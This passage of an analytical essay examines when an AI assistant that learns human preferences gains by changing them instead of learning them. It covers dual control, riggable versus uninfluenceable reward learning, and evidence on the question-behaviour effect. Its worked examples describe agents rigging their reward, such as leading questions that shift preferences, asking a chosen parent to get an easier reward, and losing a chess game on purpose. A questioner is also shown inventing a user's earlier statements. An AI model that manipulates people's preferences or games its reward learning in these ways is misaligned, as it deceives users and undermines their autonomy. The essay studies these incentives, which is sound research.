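| Leading | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
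| Slanted | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.17 |

The leading and slanted questions produce the same share of "a" answers, but an "a" should leave the assistant 96 per cent sure after the leading question and only 64 per cent sure after the slanted one. To update correctly, the assistant has to know how the question affects people.

### Preferences that stay, drift or move

In the simplest assistance POMDP, nothing changes the preference, so the prediction step does not change the belief. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the parameters "static", and Laidlaw and colleagues draw θ once, at the start of each episode. The assistant benefits from asking questions, but the benefit eventually runs out. In the running example, a second neutral question adds only 0.018 to the expected payoff of each later service, and no number of questions can raise that payoff above 0.80, the value it would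 have if the assistant saw the preference directly.

The assistant has no instrumental control incentive on a fixed preference, because no arrow runs from its actions to θ. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly claim that assistance games remove incentives for deception because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward and not on human feedback. This gives the assistant a reason not to create a false impression of the goal, but it does not protect against changing the goal itself, which their model assumes cannot happen.

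Now suppose the preference drifts. Each night, 10 per cent of people switch between a and b, whatever the assistant did that day. After an answer of "b", the assistant puts the probability of a at 0.1. To allow for the drift, it raises this to 0.18 after one night, 0.244 after two and 0.369 after five. After six nights the probability is 0.395, and the assistant goes back to serving a. The answer was worth 0.22 on the day the person gave it, 0.156 a day later and about 0.005 on the fifth day. The assistant therefore has a recurring reason to ask, but still no incentive to control the preference, because its actions don't affect how the preference changes.

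A person's behaviour can change even when the reward parameter does not. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) considers people who are still learning which options they like. Its trained assistants improved results for all four suboptimal learning strategies it tested. An assistant that assumed people knew what they liked and only occasionally made mistakes could leave them worse off than having no assistant. Someone who tries b for the first time and then keeps choosing it may have discovered an old preference, acquired a new one, or repeated a mistake, and each possibility calls for a different update.

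In the third case, T depends on the assistant's action. Suppose each leading question causes half of the people who still prefer b to switch to a, the change lasts, and only the current preference counts. The expected payoff of a service after a series of questions is then as follows.

| Questions already asked | All neutral | All leading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.738 | 0.917 |
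| No limit on the number | approaches 0.80 | approaches 1 |

The advantage of the leading question grows from 0.09 after one question to 0.179 after two. Repeated learning can at most reach the value of serving people what they already want, while repeated influence can exceed it because it eventually leaves nobody who prefers b. An analysis of a single question can therefore understate how much an assistant would gain by changing people's preferences.

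The assistant has a reason to ask in all three cases, but it has an instrumental control incentive on the preference only in the third.

### Dual control

Engineers met this problem decades earlier, when they had to steer systems whose properties they did not fully know. Alexander Feldbaum argued in 1960 that a controller should probe a system as well as direct it, and called this dual control. In *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, Tse (1974) combined Feldbaum's idea with the principle of optimality behind the Bellman equation. In *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) said that an action has a dual effect if it affects the controller's uncertainty about the state as well as the state itself. The leading question has a dual effect in this sense when the state is a preference.

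Bar-Shalom and Tse distinguish two kinds of policy. A feedback policy chooses actions using only the measurements made so far, so any learning is a side effect. A closed-loop policy also accounts for future measurements and how the current action affects how informative they will be, so it can choose actions in order to learn.

Bar-Shalom and Tse later split the expected cost of an action into three parts in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (1976). The first is the cost if the predictions were exact. The second, the caution term, covers present uncertainty and future noise. The controller can't remove these, but its action affects how much they add to the cost. The third, the probing term, covers the uncertainty that will remain when later decisions are made, which an informative action can reduce.

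In their example, a controller has two periods to keep a quantity near zero. A constant force pushes the quantity away, and the controller's input passes through a gain of unknown size. In the first of seven simulated cases, the best input would be 2.53 if only the deterministic part of the cost counted. A larger input makes the result less predictable but reveals more about the gain. Here the unpredictability matters more, and the best input they found in 10,000 simulated runs was 1.63. Their closed-loop approximation chose 1.33, which was somewhat too cautious.

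In one of the seven cases, the best estimate of the gain is zero, so the direction of the input's effect is unknown. A controller that treats this estimate as exact never probes. It applies no input in either period, learns nothing about the gain and has an average cost of 24.10. The best first-period input found, 1.67, reveals the direction in time for the second period and lowers the average cost to 17.60. In the other six cases caution outweighed probing, and more sophisticated methods did not always beat simple ones.

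An assistant that does not know how strongly it can influence people has a reason to be cautious, because a strong pitch could have unpredictable effects. It also has a reason to probe by trying a pitch and seeing what happens, if it expects to use the result later. It may then change someone's preference to learn how easily preferences change, even when the pitch lowers its payoff that day.

### Acting on the best estimate

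A problem has certainty equivalence if it is always optimal to treat the best estimate as exact. The serving problem does not have this property, because the assistant should keep serving a even when b is slightly more likely to be the preference. An assistant that treated its best guess as certain would also have no reason to ask a question, because it would believe it had nothing left to learn.

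The 1974 theorem of Bar-Shalom and Tse concerns linear systems with quadratic costs. In *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, Derpich and Yüksel (2022) restate it as the claim that certainty equivalence holds for all cost weights exactly when the variance after each measurement does not depend on past controls. They show that one direction is wrong, because certainty equivalence can hold even when controls affect later uncertainty.

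In their counterexample, an instrument shows nothing at odd steps and only the sign of the state at even steps. The sign is most informative when the state is equally likely to be positive or negative. At the first step the expected state is zero, so any push makes the next sign easier to predict and therefore less informative. The control thus affects later uncertainty. But a controller that acts on its best estimate applies no push anyway, which is also the best choice for learning, so the value of learning does not change the decision.

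Jacobs and Patchell (1972), in *Caution and probing in stochastic control*, found that the best control rule may need explicit terms for caution and probing when the problem is not linear-quadratic. An assistant that chooses between two options for people with two possible preferences faces a problem very different from a linear-quadratic one.

### A preference on a scale

The two effects are easy to separate when the preference is a single number. Suppose Θ is the number of spoonfuls of sugar a person wants in their tea. The assistant's prior for Θ is a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. Its action shifts the preference by a known amount u, and the person then gives an answer y, which equals the new preference plus independent normal noise with variance 1.

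Prediction moves the mean to 2 + u and leaves the variance at 1. After the answer, the variance is

(1 × 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.5,

and the mean is 2 + u + 0.5(y − 2 − u). The shift u appears in the mean but not in the variance. The assistant knows how far it moved the preference and can allow for it, so every shift leaves it equally uncertain. No shift is worth making for the sake of information.

Suppose another question is more precise, with a noise variance of 0.25. The posterior variance falls to (1 × 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.2. If this question also shifts the preference, it has a dual effect.

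Whether the assistant gains from the shift depends on its objective. Let its loss be the squared gap between the sugar served and the sugar wanted, plus the square of the amount served, because sugar is expensive. The best amount is half the expected preference. If m is the mean after the shift and v is the variance after the answer, the expected loss is

0.5 + 0.5v + 0.5m².

If the assistant neither asks a question nor shifts the preference, the loss is 3. The ordinary question reduces it by 0.25 and the more precise one by 0.4. Persuading the person to want one spoonful less reduces it by 1.5, whichever question the assistant asks. A precise question that also persuades therefore reduces the loss by 1.9, with 0.4 coming from information and 1.5 from control. Unlike in the choice between a and b, this split is unique, because the variance and the mean appear in separate terms of the loss.

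This separation depends on knowing the size of the shift. If a pitch's effect has a mean of −1 spoonful and a variance of 1, the variance of the assistant's belief rises to 2 before the answer, and after an ordinary answer it is 0.67 instead of 0.5. This added uncertainty gives the assistant a reason for caution.

If a preference drifts randomly between questions, the assistant never finishes learning it, even when the assistant has no influence over it. With a fixed preference, repeated ordinary questions reduce the variance of the assistant's belief to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the preference also drifts between questions by a random amount with variance 0.5, each answer brings the belief's variance down to 0.5 and the next drift raises it back to 1.

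### What learning does to the average belief

An assistant should not expect learning to move its belief in a direction it can predict. If it expected tomorrow's evidence to make it more confident in a, it should be more confident already. To see this in the update, multiply the correction equation by the probability of each answer and add up. For each θ′, the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, so

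Σ_o P(o | b, a) b′(θ′) = b⁻(θ′).

Correction moves individual beliefs but not their average. Any change in the average must come from prediction, when the preference itself changes.

After the neutral question, half of people say "a" and half say "b", so the expected belief in a is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. After the leading question, the expected belief that the person now prefers a (Θ1) is 0.675 + 0.075 = 0.75. The expected belief that they originally preferred a (Θ0) is still 0.5, because the question can't change what they wanted before it was asked. Answering "a" to the leading question raises that belief to 0.64 and answering "b" lowers it to 0.17, but 70 per cent of people answer "a" and 30 per cent answer "b", so the average is 0.5.

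This suggests testing for influence by checking whether the action changes the expected belief about the current preference. The test should compare the expected belief under different actions, not with the belief before the question, because drift can also change it. If people switch to preference a overnight by themselves, the expected belief in a rises whatever the assistant asks.

The test also requires a correct model. An assistant that mistook the leading question for a neutral one would expect an average belief of 0.5. Since 70 per cent of people would say "a", its average belief would actually be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Someone auditing many conversations could notice the rise and treat it as evidence that the model is wrong. But the rise wouldn't show that preferences had changed, because the slanted question would produce the same 0.66 without changing anybody's preference.

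A more basic limitation is that influence can leave the average belief unchanged, even with a perfect model. Suppose half of people prefer a and half prefer b, and a question reverses everyone's preference. Half still prefer each option, so the expected belief about Θ1 stays at 0.5. A changed average still shows influence if the model is correct.

Applying the test later would often catch this question. If the assistant has already heard "b", it believes with probability 0.1 that the person prefers a, and the swapping question would raise this to 0.9. But if the assistant can ask the question only at the start, before it has learned anything about the person, it can't make this comparison.

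### Rigging what one will learn

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to want while acting on it. It distinguishes the same two properties as the swapping question.

In their notation, a history h is the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations. An environment μ determines how the world responds to those actions, and a prior ξ gives the agent's initial probabilities for the possible environments. A learning process ρ assigns probabilities to reward functions R once the history is complete. It is uninfluenceable if there is some rule η, linking environments to reward functions, such that for every history and every R

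P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ).

The right-hand side describes ordinary learning about a fact. The history is evidence about which environment the agent is in, and the environment, not the agent, determines the reward function.

The other property, being unriggable, concerns only averages. A process is unriggable if, from any point in any history, the agent's expected final reward function is the same under every policy, and riggable otherwise. An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, because averaging the right-hand side over future histories leaves only the agent's current probabilities for the environments, which don't depend on its future policy.

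Learning Θ0 is uninfluenceable even if the assistant can ask a leading question, because the person's original preference is already fixed. Learning Θ1 is riggable because the expected belief in a is 0.5 after a neutral question and 0.75 after a leading one. Uninfluenceability concerns only what the assistant learns, so an assistant with an uninfluenceable objective can still change Θ1 as a side effect.

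Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as settling which career is right. Being a banker is easier to reward, with a payoff of 10 compared with 1 for being a doctor. The kind of learning depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Kind of process |
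|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, on either career | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child learns the same thing from asking either one. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing a career. If banking has the larger payoff, a child who wants that payoff will ask the mother.

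The middle row is less obvious. The child can't favour either career by choosing a parent, since both are equally likely to say "banker". But in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes banker certainly the right career, while asking the father makes it certainly doctor. No fact about that world could make both certain, so the choice of parent still affects the result.

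Armstrong and colleagues also show that an agent can exploit an unriggable process. In their example, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides which side it plays. Normally it is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch so that it is rewarded if that side loses instead. Whether or not it presses the switch, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win. The expected reward function is the same, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by pressing the switch, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

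Like the swapping question, the switch leaves the average unchanged but reverses the result in every individual case. The agent gains because the coin determines both its reward function and the side it plays. The gain depends on how these two are paired, which the average reward function does not capture.

### From unriggable back to uninfluenceable

Despite this example, Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly with a larger set of environments, that has the same probabilities of observations and the same expected reward function after every history. An agent's expected payoff depends only on these two things, so the same policies are optimal in both processes.

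In this construction, each environment specifies what the agent would observe after each possible action, and resembles a person's response function. Since the agent sees only one of the responses, the others can be combined in many ways.

The new process assigns a reward function to each pair of answers from the parents who answer independently. B is the banker's reward function and D is the doctor's.

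| Mother would say | Father would say | Assigned reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | Banker | 1.5B − 0.5D |
| Banker | Doctor | 0.5B + 0.5D |
| Doctor | Banker | 0.5B + 0.5D |
| Doctor | Doctor | 1.5D − 0.5B |

If the child hears "banker" from the mother, the first two rows are equally likely, and their average is exactly B. The same holds for the other three possible histories. The child now appears to be learning a fact that no choice of parent can affect.

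The swapping question fits the same table. Suppose the assistant can ask either a neutral question or the swapping one, and people answer truthfully about what they want at that moment. Anyone who would say "a" to one question would say "b" to the other. This is like the case where the parents always disagree and the child does not know which parent favours which career. Each question has an even chance of producing "a", so the process is unriggable. But it is influenceable, because for the same person the neutral question makes one preference certain and the swapping question the other.

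To make this process uninfluenceable, the construction treats the answers to the two questions as independent coin flips. It includes people who would say "a" to both, although no such people exist. An assistant that asks only one question can't distinguish the construction from the original process.

So the converse does not rule out that the swapping question reverses what a person wants. The two processes have the same average reward function and lead to the same behaviour, even though the assistant reverses a person's preference in one and only learns something in the other. Ruling out a reversal requires knowing how each person would have responded to both questions, or at least what they wanted before the assistant asked. For the chess agent, the equivalent uninfluenceable process leads to the same policy as the original, which is to press the switch and lose.

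### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty, meaning that it never picks a policy that is sure to do worse than some alternative on every reward function it might learn.

Riggable processes have no such guarantee. In the earlier example, the child's mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". If asking the mother now reduces the child's reward by 1, asking her still yields 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 for asking the father, so the child asks her. But under either reward function taken separately, asking her yields 1 less than asking the father. The child accepts this loss in order to be judged by the easier reward function. The paper also proves that for every riggable process, there is some relabelling of the reward functions under which the best policy involves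 a sacrifice of this kind.

A small simulation shows how this affects the agent's reason to ask. The agent starts in a grid with money one square north, a stethoscope one square south, its father one square west and its mother two squares east. Collecting the money gives a reward of 10 if banker is the right career, collecting the stethoscope gives 1 if doctor is, and each move subtracts 0.1. Until the agent has asked someone, its learning process assigns equal probability to the two careers, even if the agent knows what its parents would say. Armstrong and colleagues compared this agent with one whose goal was whichever career the mother would name if asked, and they treated her answer as the correct one.

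| What the parents would say | What the first agent learns to do | Payoff by its own reckoning | Payoff by the mother's answer | Payoff of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answers independently | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
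| They agree, on either career | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent already knows the mother's answer but makes a detour to hear it, because her answer counts only once she has said it. In the second row, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids asking and keeps its half-claim to the banker's reward. In both rows, the agent's reason for asking or not asking is unrelated to finding out what is true. In the third row, it asks the father because he is nearer, and when the parents disagree it pursues the wrong career.

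How often an agent asks questions is therefore a poor measure of how much it values learning. When the learning process is riggable, the agent can have reason to ask questions that give it no information and to avoid questions that would settle what the person prefers. In an assistance POMDP with a fixed preference and a correct model, an agent that knew what the person would say would already have updated its belief, so it would have no reason to do either.

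This security comes from deciding in advance what counts as the right preference and how behaviour reveals it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Designers may want people to be able to correct an assistant's idea of what it should learn, but the assistant may then gain by influencing those people.

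## Whether asking people changes what they want

The running example assumes that a leading question changes the preference of half the people who prefer b. Real questions may have a much weaker effect, or none.

Experiments on whether asking people changes what they want have to separate three possible effects. A question may change the preference itself, draw attention to an existing preference so that the person acts on it more consistently, or change only what the person says. If only the report changes, records of behaviour should show no effect. If the question only draws attention, it should push people towards options they already like and away from those they dislike. If the preference itself changes, the change should show up in behaviour, last beyond the conversation, and also occur in people who initially had the opposite preference.

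### Asking people what they intend to do

Market researchers came across the problem because they routinely ask people what they plan to buy. Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993), in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?*, found that asking people once whether they intended to buy a product increased their later purchases. Asking repeatedly made people with little intention of buying less likely to buy with each round. Both effects were weaker among people who had experience with the product.

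Researchers call the influence of a question on later behaviour the question-behaviour effect. Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016), in *The question-behaviour effect*, describe a 1980 experiment by Steven Sherman as the original demonstration. Some participants predicted whether they would do various things, and others made no prediction. Later, 31 per cent of those who had made predictions reported doing something socially desirable, compared with 4 per cent of those who had not. For undesirable behaviour, the figures were 40 and 68 per cent.

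Three reviews from about 2016 pooled the experiments. *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect* (Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, 2016) covered 104 published and unpublished studies. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) covered 116 tests with 54,985 participants, and Wilding and colleagues covered 94 tests. A later review, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020), included only randomised trials on health, with about 104,000 participants.

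All four give the effect as a standardised difference, which is the gap in average behaviour between people who answered questions and people who did not, divided by the standard deviation. The last column of the table uses the usual logistic conversion to express this as the share of people who would do something after a question if half of them would have done it without one.

| Estimate | Standardised difference | 95 per cent interval | Share after a question, from 50 per cent |
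|---|---|---|---|
| Spangenberg and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.24 to 0.32 | 62 |
| Wood and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 | 61 |
| Wood and colleagues, corrected for missing studies | 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.21 | 57 |
| Wilding and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.11 to 0.18 | 56 |
| Miles and colleagues | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 | 53 |
| Miles and colleagues, preregistered trials only | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 | 49 |

The estimated effects are smaller when the evidence is held to stricter standards. Wood and colleagues' data contained a disproportionate number of small studies with large effects, which suggests that small studies with weak results often went unpublished. Wood and colleagues estimated that 18 such studies were missing, and adding these lowered the effect from 0.24 to 0.15. Wilding and colleagues found smaller effects in studies with a lower risk of bias. In the review by Miles and colleagues, the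 six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, with 59,053 participants in total, showed no effect on average, while the other 37 trials showed an effect of 0.09.

Still, the average of the preregistered trials is not conclusive, because one of them, on bowel cancer screening, supplied 39,538 participants, and the six results differed from each other by more than chance would explain. Some questions may therefore have an effect even if most do not. Miles and colleagues conclude that the effect is real but small and inconsistent. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary on the review by Wood and colleagues, judged the case for using the effect in public health "currently limited".

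The leading question raises the share who prefer a from 50 to 75 per cent, a standardised difference of about 0.6. Suppose instead that a question had the effect Wood and colleagues first estimated, and that all of it came from b-preferrers who now prefer a. Asking it would then raise the assistant's payoff by about 0.04 more than a neutral question would, if the later preference counts. With the estimate from the health trials, the gain would be about 0.01. Learning the preference raises the payoff by 0.22, so the reason to ask a single question would be almost entirely to learn the preference. This is less reassuring when an assistant asks many questions, or can search for the rare wording that changes preferences.

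### What the question changed

Asking people questions probably changes what they do, not only what they say they do. Wood and colleagues found a standardised difference of 0.25 in studies that used objective measures, such as medical records or direct observation, and 0.19 in studies that used self-reports. Miles and colleagues found 0.06 for both. But these results don't show that asking changes what people want, because someone who votes or flosses more after being asked about it may have wanted to all along.

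Several results suggest that questions mostly draw attention to existing preferences. In a chocolate bar experiment described by Spangenberg and colleagues, a general question about buying made people more likely to choose bars they already liked and less likely to choose bars they disliked. *The effect of measuring intent on brand-level purchase behavior* (Fitzsimons and Morwitz, 1996) found that car owners who answered a question about their intentions were more likely to buy the brand they already owned, and that their purchases matched their opinions of the brands more closely. In the diagram, this effect would be an arrow from the question to the person's behaviour, with no arrow to the preference. The behaviour would then be better evidence of what the person wanted, which would help an assistant that observed it.

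Fitzsimons and Morwitz report that first-time car buyers, by contrast, were more likely to buy brands with a large market share after being asked the same kind of question. These buyers had no previous brand to return to and may have chosen whichever brands came to mind. This looks more like forming a preference than acting on one, and it fits the weaker effects that Morwitz and colleagues found among experienced buyers.

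Attention does not fully explain the effect either. Wood and colleagues note that some studies found effects up to 12 months later, long after a question should have stopped making an attitude easier to recall. Their index of attitude accessibility explained less than 0.1 per cent of the variation between studies. People may instead change their behaviour to relieve the discomfort of noticing that it falls short of their standards, but the size of the effect did not depend on how much discomfort people were likely to feel. People may also mistake an action they can easily imagine for one they are likely to take, but the effect was smaller for actions that raters judged easier to imagine. These tests relied on ratings of whole studies, not measurements of individual participants, so they are weak evidence against any one mechanism.

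The effect also depends on the kind of question. Wood and colleagues found an effect of 0.29 when people predicted their own behaviour, but 0.12 when they stated an intention, which was not clearly different from zero. Spangenberg and colleagues cite experiments in which questions about attitudes changed behaviour less than questions about intentions did. "Which do you prefer?" is closer to an attitude question, so even the modest estimates in the table may overstate the effect of an assistant's ordinary questions.

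Wood and colleagues also found larger effects in the laboratory (0.38) than in the field (0.17), and effects faded as the time between question and behaviour grew. For risky or undesirable behaviour, they found no overall effect (−0.05), although an average like this can combine effects in opposite directions. But *Questioning behavioural intentions increases both healthy and unhealthy snacking in three studies* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues) reported three laboratory studies with 302 participants in which questions about intentions made people eat more of both healthy and unhealthy snacks.

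### Choosing an option and then liking it more

An assistant that asks "a or b?" makes a person choose, and psychologists have long suspected that choosing changes what people like. In the standard experiment, which goes back to Jack Brehm in 1956, people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. The rating of the chosen item tends to rise and that of the rejected item tends to fall. The traditional explanation is that people adjust their preferences to justify the choice.

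Chen and Risen (2010) objected that the ratings would spread apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice reveals something about the preference that the first ratings missed, so grouping people by their choices also groups them by what they already preferred.

A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose someone's preference between a and b never changes, and they give both options the same rating at first. The second time, they rate the option they prefer one point higher with probability 0.7, and the other option one point higher with probability 0.3. On average, the preferred option is then 0.4 points ahead. Their choice matches their preference 90 per cent of the time, with errors that are independent of the ratings. The average gap between the chosen and rejected options in the second round is

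0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32 points,

up from zero in the first round. It looks as if the choice changed the preference, but the choice only revealed it.

Researchers can correct for this by comparing these people with others who rate everything twice before choosing. In the example, the second group would show the same gap of 0.32, even though their choice came too late to affect either rating. Any real effect of choosing is the amount by which the first group's gap exceeds the second's. Chen and Risen ran this comparison and found that the ratings spread apart in the second group too, so much of the earlier evidence was weaker than it had seemed.

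Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) designed a choice that could not reveal what people preferred. Participants believed they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed past too quickly to see, but no destinations appeared. They still rated a destination higher after being told they had chosen it, but not when a computer had made the choice. A meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled experiments that avoid Chen and Risen's problem and still found an effect of choice on ratings. Choosing therefore seems to change people's evaluations, but by less than the older experiments implied. These experiments usually measure ratings, though, so they are better evidence of a changed evaluation than of a lasting change in what people would pick.

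Even a carefully worded question could influence preferences in this way. Suppose an assistant's question doesn't favour either option, and 10 per cent of people name the wrong one by mistake. Half of those people then come to prefer what they said. Equal numbers move in each direction, so half the population still prefers each option. But 2.5 per cent of all people now want a because they asked for it by mistake, and another 2.5 per cent want b for the same reason. If the later preference counts, this adds 0.025 × 1 + 0.025 × 0.6 = 0.04 to the neutral question's payoff of 0.72. In a satisfaction survey, the assistant would appear to be better at understanding people.

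Stating one opinion can also affect the next. White, Pothos and Busemeyer (2014) showed people a positive image and then a negative one, or the reverse, and asked some of them to rate the first image before seeing the second. Those who had rated the first image judged the second more extremely, rating a negative image as worse after a positive one and a positive image as better after a negative one. Because the ratings came in quick succession, either people's impressions or their use of the scale may have changed. In either case, an assistant that asks about several options in a row would be wrong to treat the answers as independent.

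### Changing the wording for a learning algorithm

AI developers collect preferences on a large scale for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an algorithm infers a reward function from people's comparisons of different behaviours. The algorithm needs a model of how people's values lead to their answers. The usual approach is to look for a model that fits people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get people to answer in the way a given model assumes.

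The participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The researchers had taught them the scoring rules, under which the vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for a coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. Under the partial return model of preference, people favour the path that collects more points, while under the regret model they favour the path with fewer bad decisions. The two models can predict different choices, for example when a vehicle makes sensible moves but hasn't yet reached its destination.

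The experiment on wording had three groups of nine people. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" The second was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to favour the partial return model, and the third was asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to favour the regret model. With both reworded questions, answers moved slightly towards the intended model, but the shift was statistically significant only for partial return (p < 0.05). The test compared individual answers, and each person gave many, so the evidence is weaker than if each answer had come from a different person.

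In a follow-up with ten people per group, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. Neither intended shift was significant. One wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly moved answers towards the regret model, although it was meant to favour a different one. The researchers could influence the answers but could not reliably predict the direction.

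Stronger interventions worked better. Showing people each path's score under the intended model moved their answers clearly towards that model (p < 0.01), in an experiment with about 40 people per group. Training people to apply the model also moved their answers clearly towards it (p < 0.01), with ten people per group. The training carried over from one game to another for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because calculating regret tired people out.

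Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change only how people use their values to produce answers. They write that their approach "does not seek to alter the human's unobserved reward function". The design makes it plausible that this function stayed the same, since participants' goals came from rules they had just learned. In the diagram, the wording affects the answer but not the preference. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" is arguably a different question, so people can answer it differently without misreporting anything.

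The changed wording often helped the algorithm. In the first wording experiment, reward functions learned from answers to the reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group's answers. The designers therefore got better information by influencing people to give answers that were easier to interpret.

### Systems that choose which question to ask

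Current systems for adaptive questioning mostly ignore the possibility of influence. CAPE, the method in Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, finds out how a new user wants a problem explained, for instance in how much detail or with which kind of example. It treats the user's preference profile as the hidden state of a POMDP. Each question asks about one criterion, such as the level of detail, and CAPE picks the one with the highest expected information gain. If z summarises what distinguishes this user from others, the gain is

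(uncertainty about z now) − (expected uncertainty about z after the answer).

CAPE uses the answers to update its estimate of the user's profile, which it treats as fixed. After five questions, CAPE's responses matched users' preferences 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.5 per cent for a questioner trained by reinforcement learning.

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) chooses survey questions by how much their answers should help predict a person's other answers. It assumes that people's values stay "largely consistent across tasks". Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call their method *Preference Construction*, but it constructs a model of the preference. They assume that each person has an intrinsic value function, and choose comparisons to reduce uncertainty about it.

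The evaluations cannot reveal a mistake in this assumption. CAPE questioned simulated users with fixed profiles, and VISTA drew on survey answers that people had given before the system selected anything, so a question could not have changed what the person wanted in either case. A related problem appeared when Bose and colleagues made the simulated users more talkative. The questioner trained by reinforcement learning began to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user went along with them. This result does not show whether real people would do the same.

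Information gain becomes ambiguous if questions can change preferences. In the running example, the assistant starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which option the person wants. An answer to the neutral question reduces this to 0.47 bits on average, a gain of 0.53. After the leading question and its answer, the assistant has 0.40 bits of uncertainty about the current preference. If the assistant scores questions by the total fall in uncertainty, the leading question scores higher, at 0.60 bits. But 0.19 bits of that fall come from making people's preferences more alike, and only 0.41 come from the answer. The answer provides just 0.15 bits about the original preference.

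When a preference is fixed, all these ways of scoring a question agree, so designers have not needed to choose between them. But if a question can change what people want, a system designed to be certain about what they currently want may do best by making their wants more predictable.

Some work on recommendation allows for preferences that develop during a conversation. *When and How to Ask* (Xia, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes users as moving from vague wishes to concrete ones. Its 328 participants read prepared conversations and picked the system's next reply. Early in a conversation they favoured questions about attributes, such as a film's genre, and later they favoured comparisons between particular films. The study shows which questions people find suitable at each stage, but it does not measure whether the earlier questions shaped the preferences that the later ones asked about.

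### If there is no preference before the question

People may have no preference to find until someone asks. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported experiments in which people compared a bet with a high chance of a small win to one with a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. If they had been using a fixed ranking, they should have put the higher price on the bet they chose. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often build their preferences while being questioned, and that the method of questioning helps determine the result.

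If this is right, the original preference Θ0 may not exist for some choices. For those choices, an assistant could not observe Θ0, so there would be no value of information, and an objective that rewards the assistant for serving Θ0 would be undefined. It would also be hard to distinguish a neutral question from a leading one, because there would be no existing preference for a neutral question to reveal.

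One reply is that construction is a matter of degree. The car owners who became more loyal to their brand must have already had some attitude for the question to bring out. Something about a person also evidently persists from one question to the next. When Xu and colleagues used a person's survey answers to predict their other answers on social values, accuracy was 8.7 percentage points higher than with somebody else's profile. But the improvement was small on another survey, about medicine, science and general beliefs about the world. And a person's answers might agree partly because all the questions have the same format, while Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals appear when the format changes. If we accept this reply, we can keep Θ0 for familiar choices but must largely give it up for new ones, such as a first car, where an assistant's help may be most useful.

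Another baseline is the preference that would exist if nobody asked. Experiments on the question-behaviour effect use this baseline, since their control groups answer no questions. For the health behaviours in the review by Miles and colleagues, people behaved almost the same on average whether or not they answered questions, so the baseline is at least well defined for a population. It is harder to find for an individual, because the assistant has to infer it without asking. People whom no assistant questions are also still influenced by advertisements and shop displays, and someone has to justify counting those influences as the person's own.

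The reply that best fits the diagrams replaces Θ0 with the response function. Even if someone has no preference yet, there may be a fact about what they would prefer after each question, and observing it can have value. Suppose the assistant can ask people either to choose between a and b or to put a price on each, and everyone answers according to the preference they then form.

| Type of person | Share | Prefers after choosing | Prefers after pricing |
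|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent on a | 1/4 | a | a |
| Consistent on b | 1/4 | b | b |
| Depends on the question | 1/4 | a | b |
| Depends on the question | 1/4 | b | a |

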